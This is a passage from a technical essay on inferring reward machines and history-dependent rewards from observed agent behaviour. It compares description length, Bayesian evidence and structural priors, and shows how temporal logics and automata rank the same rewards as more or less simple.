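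The trouble is that the number of state sequences grows exponentially with their length. On the patrol task, histories of up to nine steps gave about 382,000 trajectories and 414 million negative examples, which took up almost 25 gigabytes. The 2026 paper therefore adds a method for choosing which histories to ask about:

1. Solve the problem with short histories, and take a sample of the candidate machines that remain.
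2. Look for pairs of slightly longer histories that end in the same state and split the sample evenly, so that half of the candidates put both histories in the same node and half do not.
3. Find out how the agent would act after each history in the most evenly split pairs. If its action probabilities differ, discard every candidate that puts the two histories in the same node.
4. Repeat with longer histories until only one machine remains, apart from names.

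On the patrol task, 1,152 candidates remained after histories of six steps. With samples of 200 candidates and 250 queries at each further step, 29 of 30 trials reached the true machine and labels by length 13. With samples of 100, 25 did. The final set contained 36 solutions that differed only in how the nodes and labels were named, with six ways to name each. Choosing the queries at random left an average of 378 candidates. The chosen queries produced fewer than 300,000 negative examples, and the procedure took about half as long as the exhaustive one.

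In a warehouse task, a robot had to alternate between a pickup point and a drop-off point while avoiding a danger zone. More than 150,000 candidates fit the three-step histories, and Shehab and colleagues kept 10,000 of them. With samples of 100, all 15 trials reached the right answer by length 12, while random queries had made almost no progress by length 20.

These grids are small, and a fixed set of recordings can't answer the queries. The observer must be able to put the agent through a chosen history and then learn its exact action probabilities. An observer who can do this with the recharging robot could simply place the dry robot next to the brown tile.

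### Choosing among the machines that fit

Negative examples set a minimum number of nodes but no maximum, because duplicating a node in a machine that fits gives a larger machine with the same behavior. The preference for few nodes decides between them. It is a very strict simplicity prior, since one extra node counts against a machine more than any complication in its rewards. Researchers who work with visible rewards often use the same rule, and *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* also uses SAT solvers to find the smallest machine that fits. The limit u_max is a second preference for small machines, and the guarantee about the length of histories depends on it.

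In the patrol task, the agent's behavior rules out Markovian rewards, and this preference serves only to exclude machines with five or more nodes. The recordings of the detour are consistent with both kinds of reward, so the choice depends on what each node may hold. If a node may hold any Markovian reward, as in Toro Icarte and colleagues' general machines, one node is enough, and the rule selects the Markovian explanation because it does not count the penalty for doubling back as added complexity. The rule selects a reward with memory if nodes may hold only one number per label, because one node is then too few.

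## Three ways to measure the simplicity of a reward

Existing measures of a reward's simplicity fall into three groups. *Description length* is the number of bits needed to write down a reward, or a reward together with the behavior. *Bayesian evidence* is the probability of the behavior under a class of rewards, averaged over the prior within that class. It is low for a class that could fit almost any behavior. A *structural prior* directly favors certain forms of reward, such as those with few nodes or few nonzero values.

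A small example is enough to compare them. Suppose the robot keeps arriving at a junction where one turn leads to the drying tile and the other to the charger. An observer records 20 visits. The robot chooses the drying tile on 9 of the 10 visits when it is wet and on 1 of the 10 when it is dry. In the memoryless class, the robot chooses the drying tile with the same unknown probability θ on every visit. In the class with memory, it has one probability for wet visits and another for dry ones.

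The best single value of θ is 1/2, which gives the recorded choices a probability of (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. The best pair of values, 0.9 and 0.1, gives them a probability of 0.9¹⁸ × 0.1², or about 1 in 666, which is about 1,574 times as high. But the class with memory can never fit worse than the memoryless class, because it can always set its two probabilities equal. A fair comparison therefore needs a penalty to offset this advantage.

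### Description length

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* gives the example of a sequence of 10,000 digits that repeats 0001. A one-line program prints it, whereas the results of 10,000 coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than the list of results. For a reward, the program would take a step or a history as input and output a number. A program for the drying rule needs only a few lines, but one for a table of unrelated numbers has to contain the whole table.

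Kolmogorov complexity is a theoretical ideal that cannot be used directly as a score, because no algorithm can find the shortest program for every object. It also depends on the programming language. Switching between two general-purpose languages changes it by at most a constant, but when there is little data, that constant can be large enough to determine the result.

Practical methods use a more limited language and a *two-part code*. Imagine that the observer has to send the robot's choices to someone else in as few bits as possible. The message first states a hypothesis H and then gives the data D with the help of H, so its total length is

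L(H) + L(D | H)

The best hypothesis is the one with the shortest total description length. The second part of the description, which encodes the data D given the hypothesis H, has a standard length of −log₂ P(D | H), so a choice with probability 1/2 takes one bit and a choice with probability 1/8 takes three. If H is true, no other code is shorter on average. The first part, which describes H itself, has no standard length.

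One of Grünwald's codes works well for the junction. The best-fitting probability is always a count divided by the number of visits, so the message only has to include the count. For the memoryless class, there are 21 possible counts, from 0 to 20, so encoding one takes log₂ 21, or 4.4 bits. The choices take another 20 bits, for a total of 24.4. The class with memory needs two counts from 0 to 10, which take 6.9 bits, but it fits better, so the choices take only 9.4 bits. Its total is 16.3 bits, so the class with memory is preferred by about 8 bits.

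This code is somewhat wasteful. Grünwald points out that it distinguishes between values of θ that fit the data almost equally well, and that coarser steps would need only roughly ½ log₂ n bits per probability for n visits. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) notes the same freedom in two-part codes for neural networks, where the prior over the network's weights determines the description length.

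Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, score whole tasks in two parts. They add the number of bits that encode a task's automaton to the weighted "surprise" of the demonstrations, which is the negative logarithm of their probability. Their experiments use a weight of 1. Because the surprise uses natural logarithms, measuring both parts in bits would require a weight of about 1.44, so their score favors tasks with short encodings a little more than a literal two-part code would.

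Refined minimum description length, the version Grünwald prefers, replaces the encoding of θ with a penalty that measures how many different behaviors a class can fit well. This penalty doesn't depend on how θ is written. To calculate it, we find the highest probability the class can give each possible sequence of the robot's choices by adjusting θ, add up these probabilities, and take the logarithm of the sum. The sum is more than 1 because θ changes from one sequence to the next. The penalty is 2.7 bits for the memoryless class and 4.4 bits for the class with memory, which brings the totals to 22.7 and 13.8 bits.

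### Bayesian evidence

Bayesian evidence penalizes flexibility in a similar way, without any reference to codes. It averages the probability of the data over the prior within the class:

P(D | class) = ∫ P(D | θ) P(θ) dθ

Suppose every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely in advance. The evidence for a particular sequence with k dryer choices in n visits is then k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!. The memoryless class treats all 20 visits together, and 10 of them were dryer choices, so its evidence is 1/3,879,876. In the class with memory, the wet visits and the dry visits each contribute a factor of 1/110, so its evidence is 1/12,100. The evidence favors memory by about 321 to 1.

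Now suppose the robot had chosen the dryer 5 times when wet and 5 times when dry. The evidence for the memoryless class is the same as before. The evidence for the class with memory is 1/2,772 for each condition, or 1/7,683,984 in total. The evidence therefore favors the memoryless class by about 2 to 1, even though both classes fit these choices equally well and the observer hasn't expressed any preference for simplicity.

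MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, explains this by noting that the probabilities a class gives to all possible data sets must add up to 1, so a class that can produce many different data sets can't give a high probability to each. His example is the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. The rule "add 4" fits it, and so does a cubic formula with the coefficients −1/11, 9/11 and 23/11. A theory of the form "add n" has only two whole-number parameters, the starting number and the step, while the cubic theory has a starting number and three fractions. With reasonable priors over these numbers, the evidence for the first theory is about forty million times greater.

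The evidence is the probability of the data at the best fit multiplied by an *Occam factor*. For a single parameter, the Occam factor is roughly the width of the parameter's plausible range after seeing the data divided by its width before. At the junction, it is about 1/3.7 for the memoryless class and 1/18 for the class with memory. Fit alone favors the class with memory by 1,574 to 1, and the Occam factors reduce this ratio by a factor of about 5, to 321 to 1.

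The Occam factor penalizes only parameters that the data constrain. Suppose a third class had a separate probability for visits at night, and the robot never came at night. Every value of this probability predicts the recordings equally well, so adding it leaves the evidence unchanged. It would still add eight bits to a description that uses eight bits per parameter. A reward with hundreds of free parameters can therefore have a long description and still lose little evidence.

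The observer has to choose the classes and their priors before seeing the data. A class invented afterwards to predict exactly the 20 recorded choices has evidence of 1 and beats the other two. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022) warn in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* that researchers can also overfit in this way gradually, by adjusting a prior to raise the evidence.

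### From choice probabilities to rewards

The calculation so far is about choices, but the observer wants to know about rewards. Suppose that each trip ends with the chosen tile and that both tiles are one step away. The difference in Q between the two turns is then the difference Δ between the reward for the dryer and the reward for the charger, and the Boltzmann planner chooses the dryer with probability

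θ = 1/(1 + exp(−αΔ))

This formula turns any prior on θ into a prior on Δ. Since θ rises with Δ, the probability that αΔ is below some number x equals the probability that θ is below 1/(1 + exp(−x)). If θ is uniform, that probability is 1/(1 + exp(−x)), which defines the *logistic distribution*. A uniform prior on the choice probability is therefore equivalent to a logistic prior on the reward difference. This prior on Δ is bell-shaped and centered on zero, with a standard deviation of about 1.8/α.

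A prior that is neutral about choices can thus strongly favor small differences in reward. At α = 50, the value that Topper and colleagues use, the standard deviation of the reward difference is only 0.036. A difference of 1 or more has a prior probability of less than one in 10²¹, although a reward of 1 for reaching a goal is common in gridworlds.

Suppose the observer instead considers every difference between −M and M equally likely, separately for wet and dry visits in the class with memory. With α still at 50 and M at least 1, the odds in favor of memory are about 114/M to 1. They are about 11 to 1 if M is 10, but if M is 1,000, the evidence favors the memoryless class by about 9 to 1. The recordings and the best fit are the same in each case, but widening the range lowers the Occam factor once for the memoryless class and twice for the class with memory.

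If the prior had an unlimited range, the class with memory would always lose, so MacKay insists on priors whose total probability is 1 for any comparison of this kind. A very narrow prior also weakens the case for memory, because when all reward differences are tiny, both classes predict choices close to 50–50.

### Structural priors

A structural prior directly specifies which rewards are likely. The recharging machine with three nodes and five labels has 15 entries, of which 14 give no reward and nine leave the machine in the same node. A prior that favors zero rewards and self-transitions, like Topper and colleagues', gives this machine a higher probability than one of the same size with rewards scattered through it. A template is a stricter structural prior. If the observer considers only tasks of the form "reach one thing while avoiding another", all other tasks have probability zero.

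Any such prior implies a description length, since a hypothesis with prior probability P can have a code of −log₂ P bits. Stating which of the machine's entries are nonzero takes about 5.5 bits if each entry has a 90 percent chance of giving no reward, compared with 15 bits if zero and nonzero are equally likely. MacKay concludes that minimum description length can always be interpreted as Bayesian model comparison, and vice versa. Grünwald disagrees, because some refined codes don't correspond to any prior a Bayesian would use. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, replace priors and penalties with a more general notion, luckiness functions.

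A structural prior can also set the prior odds between the two classes. If the observer thinks only one reward in ten involves memory, the odds of 321 to 1 at the junction fall to about 36 to 1. Topper and colleagues' prior can't do this, because they fix the number of nodes in advance and only compare machines of the same size.

Description length can supply the prior odds too. Grünwald recommends a similar mixed method, with an explicit code for the classes and an implicit one for the parameters inside them. Each extra bit needed to describe a class then halves its prior probability. If the history-dependent class took nine more bits to describe than the Markovian class, the odds at the junction would change from 321 to 1 in its favor to about 1.6 to 1 against it. Nine bits is little more than one character of ordinary text, so a small change in the description language could change which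 class is favored.

### When the measures disagree

The measures agree when the data are clear. The following table gives the total length in bits for three patterns of behavior, with the memoryless class first and the class with memory second. It also gives the evidence in bits, as −log₂ of its value under the uniform prior on choice probabilities.

| Dryer choices out of 10 | Two-part code | Refined code | Evidence |
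|---|---|---|---|
| 9 wet, 1 dry | 24.4 / 16.3 | 22.7 / 13.8 | 21.9 / 13.6 |
| 7 wet, 3 dry | 24.4 / 24.5 | 22.7 / 22.1 | 21.9 / 20.7 |
| 5 wet, 5 dry | 24.4 / 26.9 | 22.7 / 24.4 | 21.9 / 22.9 |

In the middle row, the two-part code narrowly favors the memoryless class, while the evidence favors memory by 2.2 to 1. The two-part code uses only the best value of each probability and includes the bits needed to state it exactly. The evidence sums over all values, including the many that fit nearly as well. Grünwald shows that for this reason the Bayesian code is never longer than a two-part code with the same prior. If the probabilities were stated more coarsely, at ½ log₂ 20 bits each, the two-part code would also slightly favor memory.

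All these scores compare only the two given classes. Grünwald warns that both minimum description length and Bayesian inference can do badly when every hypothesis considered is wrong. If the robot's choices changed only because it learned the way to the charger after the wet visits, the class with memory would still be favored by 321 to 1.

### Predicting new behavior

*Held-out likelihood* is the probability that a fitted hypothesis assigns to data not used to fit it. It also penalizes needless flexibility, because a hypothesis fitted to chance patterns in one set of recordings tends to predict another set badly.

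The evidence is the product of the probabilities a class assigns to each choice in turn, given the choices before it. With a uniform prior, after k dryer choices in m visits, the probability of another is (k + 1)/(m + 2). If the nine wet visits to the dryer come first, their probabilities are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, ..., 9/10, and the final choice of the charger has probability 1/11. The product is 1/110, as before, and any other order gives the same result. MacKay points out that leave-one-out cross-validation, a common held-out test, scores only the last prediction in the sequence, averaged over different orders. The evidence also includes the early predictions, which depend almost entirely on the prior.

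Fong and Holmes (2019) prove in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation* that the logarithm of the evidence is the sum of the cross-validation scores for every size of held-out set, including the one that leaves no data for training. In a simulation, they generated 100 points from a sloping line with noise. With a moderate prior on the slope, the evidence favored the line over a constant by about 13 to 1. When they raised the prior variance from 1 to 10,000, the evidence favored the constant by about 7 to 1. Scores that left out the early predictions favored the line under both priors.

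The same thing can happen at the junction. With reward differences of up to 1,000 in either direction, the evidence favors the memoryless class by 9 to 1. But after fitting the 20 recorded visits, the class with memory predicts the dryer with probability 0.9 when the robot is wet and 0.1 when it is dry. If 20 new visits follow the same pattern, encoding them takes 9.4 bits with these predictions and 20 bits with those of the memoryless class.

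Fong and Holmes therefore suggest training on part of the data before scoring begins. Lotfi and colleagues propose a similar score, but they don't regard sensitivity to the prior as a defect of evidence. They argue that evidence correctly measures how likely the prior was to generate the data, and that the mistake is using it to predict how well a trained model will do on new data. Evidence therefore suits an observer who wants to know whether the robot's reward has memory. But the answer is only as good as the prior on the size of the rewards, and an observer rarely has good grounds for choosing one, so a verdict that changes between M = 10 and M = 1,000 is a weak basis for conclusions about the robot.

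A sequential code, which predicts each block of data from the earlier ones, can also reveal a model's complexity without separate test data. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) measure the *regret*, which is how much longer this code is than the code of the model trained on all the data. At the junction, the corresponding figures are the Occam factors expressed in bits, 1.9 for the memoryless class and 4.2 for the class with memory. For neural networks that classify images, Yang and colleagues found correlations above 0.9 between regret and the error on new data.

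Held-out likelihood can't distinguish the two explanations of the detour, because both predict new recordings of it equally well. This also limits Grünwald's defense of simplicity. Grünwald rejects the idea that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true, and recommends them as a strategy because they predict better when data are scarce. In many settings, a two-part code with any fixed code for hypotheses will find the true source with enough data, so a poor initial preference eventually stops mattering, but more recordings of the detour would not correct one.

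## How the choice of description language changes which reward counts as simpler

An observer has to choose a language for writing a reward before measuring its length. For tasks with memory, researchers mostly use temporal-logic formulas or finite-state machines, which can rank the same rewards in opposite orders. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore distinguish a task, which is a set of trajectories, from its representation, a formula or automaton that a fixed rule turns into a string of bits. Only the representation has a length, so a simplicity prior is a prior over written descriptions, and writing the same tasks differently gives a different prior.

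### Visiting every room

Suppose a robot works on a floor of 100 tiles that contains ten rooms, and a label marks each step on which it enters a room. Once it has visited all ten rooms, in any order, it earns a reward at every step.

*Linear temporal logic*, or LTL, which Amir Pnueli introduced in the 1970s, builds conditions from labels, the connectives "and", "or" and "not", and operators that refer to other times. Some versions include operators for the past. "Once p" means that p holds now or held earlier, "previously p" means that p held one step ago, and "p since q" means that q held at some point and p has held ever since. The robot's condition is then

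once r₁ and once r₂ and … and once r₁₀

The formula has 29 symbols. An alphabet of ten labels, three connectives and three operators has 16 symbols, so each symbol takes 4 bits and the formula takes 116 bits. Each additional room adds three symbols.

A machine for the same reward needs a node for every set of rooms the robot may have visited. Suppose two histories cover different sets, and only the first includes the kitchen. If the robot then visits every room missing from the first history, that history becomes complete, but the second still lacks the kitchen. The same continuation leads to different rewards, so the machine must have been in different nodes beforehand. For n rooms, the smallest machine therefore has 2ⁿ nodes, or 1,024 for ten rooms. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) gives the same count for any set of subtasks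 that an agent can complete in any order.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues encode an automaton mainly by listing the transitions between different nodes. The automaton for ten rooms has 5,120 of these. Each takes 10 bits for the node it leaves, 10 for the node it enters and 3.3 for the label, for a total of about 119,000 bits.

A Markovian reward can also explain the robot's behavior if, in every recording, the robot takes the same shortest route through the ten rooms, never crosses its own path, and stops being recorded when it enters the last room. This reward is 1 for the usual move on each tile and 0 for any other move. With four possible moves, a table of the usual moves takes 2 bits per tile, or 200 bits in total. If the observer writes this table the same way in both languages, the same history-dependent reward is 84 bits shorter than the Markovian one when formulas describe memory,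 and about 119,000 bits longer when machines do.

The observer could also put the machine's node into the state and write the reward as a table over augmented states. This table has 100 × 1,024 = 102,400 entries. Only 100 of them are nonzero, one for each tile with all rooms visited, so a code that lists just those entries takes roughly 1,140 bits. The observer could instead use a *factored* memory of ten bits, one for each room. Each bit is on if it was on before or if the robot has just entered its room. Ten bits have 1,024 settings, so the factored memory stores exactly what the machine's node stores, but the observer writes ten short rules instead of 1,024 nodes.

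A language with the phrase "for every room" doesn't need even the ten rules. *FORM* (2025) uses first-order logic, which has such phrases, to learn reward machines for tasks like "visit all yellow checkpoints". In the search it describes for ordinary reward machines, the number of possible rules is proportional to the number of labels times the square of the number of nodes. With 1,024 nodes and ten labels, there would be at least 21 million possible rules.

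### An even number of visits

Other rewards are shorter to describe as machines. Suppose the robot toggles a lamp each time it enters the kitchen, and earns a reward at every step while the lamp is off. If the lamp was off at the start, the robot earns the reward whenever its number of entries so far is even. A two-node machine tracks this by switching nodes at each entry. Its two transitions take about 11 bits in the same code as before.

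No LTL formula expresses this condition for trajectories of every length. On finite trajectories, LTL can describe only *star-free* patterns, which are built from single labels using sequence, "or" and "not", without the star that repeats a pattern any number of times. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017), in *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)*, note that this makes LTL strictly weaker than regular expressions. Every star-free pattern has a number of repetitions after which one more makes no difference. An LTL formula must therefore treat N and N + 1 entries into the kitchen alike once N is large enough, even though one of these numbers is even and the other is odd. Adding past operators doesn't help, because LTL with both past and future operators still defines exactly the star-free patterns, a classical result that *Unique Hard Attention*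 (2025) restates.

A prior over LTL formulas therefore gives the lamp reward a probability of zero, and no number of recordings can raise it. The observer would end up with whichever formula comes closest to fitting the recordings.

If trajectories have a maximum length, a formula can express the condition by covering each possible number of entries. The formula then gets longer as the maximum rises, while the machine still has two nodes. The lamp reward would have a very small prior probability instead of zero.

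Brafman and colleagues use linear dynamic logic on finite traces, which allows regular expressions inside temporal operators. In this logic, a short formula can express the lamp's condition that the trajectory consists of pairs of entries, with any other steps in between. The logic can express everything that LTL can on finite trajectories, and its worst-case computational complexity is no higher. An observer who switched to it would give the lamp reward an ordinary prior probability.

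The lengths so far are as follows.

| Reward | LTL formula | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| All ten rooms visited | 116 bits | About 119,000 bits |
| Even number of entries into the kitchen | No formula | About 11 bits |
| Markovian table of moves | 200 bits | 200 bits |

An observer who doesn't want to choose between the two languages can allow both and add one bit to each description to state which language it uses. The rooms then take 117 bits and the lamp about 12. This protects against choosing the worse of the two languages, but the observer still has to decide which languages to allow.

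### Size gaps between logics and automata

Translating a description from one language to another can make it much longer, as happens with past operators in linear temporal logic (LTL). These operators add no expressive power, since an algorithm can turn any formula that uses them into an equivalent one about the future (Lidell and Piterman, 2026, *New Translations From LTL with Past to LDBA and DPA*). But Nicolas Markey proved that the version with past operators can be exponentially shorter. *Temporal Logic with Forgettable Past* (Laroussinie, Markey and Schnoebelen, 2002) showed that adding an operator for forgetting the past can make formulas exponentially shorter again.

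Artale, Geatti and colleagues (2023), in *LTL over Finite Words Can Be Exponentially More Succinct Than Pure-Past LTL*, prove that on finite trajectories, a logic with only past operators and one with only future operators can each be exponentially more compact than the other. Their example amounts to requiring that, at some later moment, each of n lamps is as it was at the start. From that moment, a past formula can compare each lamp separately with its initial setting, so its length grows in proportion to n.

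A future formula for this condition must be exponentially long. If there were a short one, adding "eventually" in front of it would give a short formula for a different condition, that some two moments agree on all the lamps. An automaton for this second condition has to keep track of which settings have already occurred. Five lamps have 32 settings, and there are more than 4 billion sets of these settings. Artale and colleagues prove that the number of states is doubly exponential in n even for nondeterministic automata. But any formula has a nondeterministic automaton whose size is at most exponential in the formula's length, so the short formula can't exist. Reversing time gives a condition for which the future formula is the short one, namely that at some earlier moment every lamp was as it is at the end.

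The gap can be even larger between formulas and deterministic automata, which have only one possible next state for each state and input symbol. A formula with only past operators has a deterministic automaton of at most exponential size, but future operators can make the automaton doubly exponential. *Probabilistic Model Checking via Families of Deterministic and Unambiguous Finite Automata* (2026) describes formulas of length polynomial in n whose deterministic automata need at least 2^(2ⁿ) states. *A Direct Translation from LTL with Past to Deterministic Rabin Automata* (2024) proves that a doubly exponential number of states is enough for formulas that mix past and future operators.

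Much less is known about translating automata into LTL. *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic* (2022) proves that, for a type of automaton that LTL can express, the formula's length is at most triply exponential in the automaton's size. At the time, nobody had proved that the growth must be more than linear.

These are worst cases, and Brafman and colleagues point out that automata built from formulas usually have a manageable size in practice. The drying rule is an example. On trips that end at the charger, a past formula for it is

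charger and not once lava and not (not drying since water)

This takes 11 symbols from an alphabet of ten, or about 37 bits. The three-node machine has six transitions between different nodes, which take about 33 bits. The description lengths in the two languages are nearly equal here, whereas they differ by a factor of a thousand for the ten rooms.

Researchers may also choose a language for reasons unrelated to length. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) compares two logics that can express the same conditions, though neither always gives the shorter formula. Constructing a strategy that satisfies a formula takes exponentially less time in one of them. An observer who chose that logic for its speed would also adopt its ranking of which tasks are simple.

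### Charging for the memory

The lengths of the drying rule leave out the labeling function, which specifies which tiles are water, lava and so on. If the observer doesn't already know the labels, they have to be described too. On the robot's eight-by-eight grid, giving each of the 64 tiles one of five labels takes 149 bits, about four times as many as the rule itself.

A Markovian table of the robot's usual moves takes 128 bits and needs no labels, because it refers to tiles by position. The drying rule is about 90 bits shorter than the table if the labels don't count toward its length, and more than 50 bits longer if they do. A better code would list only the colored tiles, with 6 bits for each tile's position and 2 for its color. The drying rule would then be shorter than the table if there are at most 11 colored tiles, and longer otherwise. Painting one more tile in a corner that the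 robot never visits could therefore change which reward counts as simpler, even though that tile has no bearing on why the robot takes the detour.

An observer who can also use labels in the Markovian explanation might replace its table with a value for the brown tile, a value for the charger and a penalty for doubling back. This version could be about as short as the drying rule, and the labels would then add the same length to both explanations.

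Which reward counts as simpler also depends on whether the observer counts the memory and its update rule. If the state already records whether the robot is wet, the central condition is "charger and not wet", which takes four symbols and is Markovian. The definition of "wet" is then part of the state's description, and the Markovian reward looks very short if the observer doesn't count that description. If the observer counts the bit, the rule that updates it and the labels that the rule reads, the total is about the same as for the history-dependent reward, because the two are the same reward written in different ways.

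Levina and colleagues' *numeric* reward machines show how much a description can leave out. In their example, a robot must collect all the boxes on a grid and deliver them to a station. The numeric machine passes through only two nodes before the task is complete, however many boxes there are, because it reads signals such as "the number of uncollected boxes has gone down" and "no boxes are left". The count itself has to be kept outside the machine. Levina and colleagues explain that an agent can't learn directly from this machine because one node stands for many stages of the task, so they unfold it into an ordinary machine whose size is exponential in the number of boxes. Under a prior that counted only nodes, the numeric machine would be simpler than the three-node machine for the drying rule.

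Methods for inferring reward machines also differ in what they count. Hyde and Santos point out that most earlier work took the labels as given. They instead infer the labels from visible rewards, and call a machine minimal if it has the fewest nodes and the fewest transitions between different nodes. When Shehab and colleagues infer the labels along with the machine, their search minimizes the number of nodes and doesn't count the labels. In the patrol task, this leaves out most of the description, because labeling 16 tiles with four rooms takes 32 bits, while the four transitions that take the machine around its cycle take 24.

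### Choosing a state by code length

Marcus Hutter proposed a way to make the trade-off between memory and prediction explicit. Hutter (2008), in *Feature Markov Decision Processes*, considers an agent that receives observations and rewards and has to decide what to remember. A map Φ turns each history into a state. It could keep the latest observation, the last two, or the entire history. Hutter (2009), in *Feature Reinforcement Learning*, scores each map by

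Cost(Φ) = L(states | actions) + L(rewards | states, actions) + L(Φ)

Each L is a code length. For every state and action, the code models the next states as independent draws with unknown probabilities, and it adds ½ log₂ n bits per probability for n draws. It encodes rewards the same way. If a map keeps too little of the history, the code for the states is short but the code for the rewards is long, because the states don't predict the rewards. Keeping too much makes the rewards predictable but requires a long code for the many states.

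In Hutter's small example, each observation is a fair coin flip, 0 or 1, and the reward is twice the previous observation plus the current one. The agent has only one action, and L(Φ) is set to zero. Hutter's formulas give the following lengths in bits after 100 steps.

| Observations remembered | States | Rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 210 | 210 |
| Last one | 106 | 117 | 223 |
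| Last two | 128 | 28 | 156 |
| Last three | 202 | 44 | 246 |

The criterion correctly selects a memory of two observations. Remembering one is worse than remembering none, because it improves the prediction of the rewards too little to offset the penalty for the extra states.

The 2008 version doesn't count the description length of the map itself. Two maps that produce the same states on the recorded history therefore tie, even if one of them contains an arbitrary exception for some later history. Hutter added L(Φ) in 2009 to break such ties in favor of the simpler map. He acknowledges that the term is redundant from a strict coding point of view, because a receiver of the states and rewards doesn't need the map to decode them. He therefore doesn't present the criterion as an ordinary two-part code, and he allows dropping L(Φ) when all the maps under consideration are fairly simple, which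 leaves the length of the definition of "wet" uncounted.

Hutter and Sunehag (2010), in *Consistency of Feature Markov Processes*, look for criteria of this kind that, given enough data, choose only among maps that meet an optimality condition. Their main result is about predicting a sequence the learner can see.

An observer doing inverse reinforcement learning can't see the rewards, so the only term that penalizes discarding history is missing. The map that discards all history then has a description length of zero and is always selected. Letting the observer fill in the missing rewards doesn't help, because a sequence of zeros has the shortest encoding and also requires no memory.

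The observer could encode the agent's actions instead. Hutter leaves them out because the agent chooses them, but for an outside observer they are the main evidence. The criterion would then select the memory that best predicts the agent's actions, but that memory may come from learning rather than from the agent's reward. On the detour, the robot's tile already predicts every move, so adding a bit for "wet" would only lengthen the code.

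### The invariance theorem

General-purpose programming languages avoid the extreme gaps between formulas and machines. A program can check ten rooms with a loop and track the lamp with a single bit that it flips, so both rewards are short. The *invariance theorem* also limits the effect of switching between such languages to a constant. For any two of them, U and V, there is a constant c such that

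|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every x

where K_U(x) is the length of the shortest program for x in U. The proof uses an interpreter, a program in U that runs programs written in V. Putting the interpreter in front of the shortest V program for x gives a U program for x, so K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works in the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter.

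The constant c doesn't depend on x, which is why theorists often ignore it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) stress in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that c can be arbitrarily large. Someone could design a language in which a favored hypothesis has the one-character description "0" and all its rivals have extremely long ones. The theorem holds for this language too, with a very large c.

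Suppose reward A is g bits shorter than reward B in U. In V, A may be up to c bits longer than it was in U and B up to c bits shorter, so the theorem guarantees the same ranking only if g is greater than 2c. An interpreter of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of text, would be very compact. Even then, the theorem would guarantee the ranking only for differences of more than 2,000 bits, and the drying rule and the table of moves differ by less than 100.

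More data can eventually outweigh the constant, but only if the two rewards predict different behavior, so more recordings of the detour would not help. At the junction, where the robot chose the dryer on 9 of 10 wet visits and 1 of 10 dry ones, the class with memory saves about 0.53 bits per visit once the observer knows the probabilities. Saving 2,000 bits would take about 3,800 visits, and the observer had 20.

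The theorem also doesn't apply to LTL formulas and reward machines, because neither can run arbitrary programs. In the example with n rooms, the gap between their description lengths grows without bound as n increases. In the lamp example, no LTL formula expresses the reward, so there is no formula length to compare with the size of the reward machine.

### Natural and shared languages

An observer can still rule out rigged languages by choosing a language before seeing any behavior and using it for every agent. Several tasks can then share one description of the labels. If the ten rooms are rectangles on a ten-by-ten grid, that description takes about 133 bits. With those bits included, the history-dependent reward for a single robot takes 249 bits, compared with 200 for its table of moves. But if two robots have tasks of this kind in the same building, each one's share of the description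 is about 67 bits, and the history-dependent reward takes about 183 bits per robot, which is shorter than the table.

An observer who knows where the reward came from has a stronger case for choosing a particular language. If engineers gave the robot its task by writing an LTL formula, short formulas may well be more common than long ones, and the lamp reward could not have been written that way. A prior over LTL formulas that favors short ones would then reflect how the reward was produced. If the reward came from evolution or from training a neural network, the length of an LTL formula has no such connection to the reward's probability.

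Without this kind of knowledge, people usually appeal to what seems natural, but experts disagree about what that is. Brafman and colleagues report that people who verify software consider future operators more natural for expressing desirable properties. Lidell and Piterman write that past operators express many properties more naturally and elegantly. As the lamp example shows, the choice between past and future operators can by itself change a formula's length exponentially.

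Armstrong and Mindermann call defining a "reasonable" language a long-standing open problem, and their own proof about planners and rewards relies on that notion. A language that reserves "0" for one favorite hypothesis is clearly unreasonable, but LTL, reward machines and ordinary programming languages are all reasonable by any common standard, as are both codes that count the bits needed for labels and codes that don't. An observer can at least check whether a preference for one reward over another still holds when the language or code changes. The preference for the drying rule over the table of moves holds when formulas are replaced by machines, but not when 149 bits are added for the labels.

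## Bayesian inference of rewards with memory, in gridworlds and in animals

Topper and colleagues extend Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning to reward machines. They write every candidate machine as two tables, one for the next node and one for the reward, both with a row per node and a column per label. The observer sees the agent's states, labels and actions but not its rewards, and knows in advance which reward values are possible and how many nodes the machine has.

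### Scoring a candidate machine

A list of states and actions is not enough for inferring a reward machine, because the same tile may call for different actions when the robot is wet and when it is dry. Topper and colleagues therefore record the sequence of labels so far along with each state and action. They score a candidate machine in four steps:

1. Form the product of the environment and the candidate, and compute the optimal Q-values in it.
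2. Run each recorded label sequence through the candidate to find which node it would be in.
3. Multiply the Boltzmann probabilities of all the recorded actions, using the Q-values for those nodes, to get the likelihood.
4. Combine the likelihood with the candidate's prior probability.

Different candidates can be in different nodes after the same recording. After "water, other tile", the true recharging machine is in the node Wet. A candidate that ignores water is still in its starting node, so it predicts that the robot will act as if dry.

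Topper and colleagues first used a uniform prior, but found it useful to favor entries that give no reward and leave the machine where it is. Suppose a machine has n nodes, m labels and G possible reward values. If i of its entries give no reward and j are self-transitions, its prior is

P(R) ∝ p_r^i · q_r^(nm − i) · p_t^j · q_t^(nm − j)

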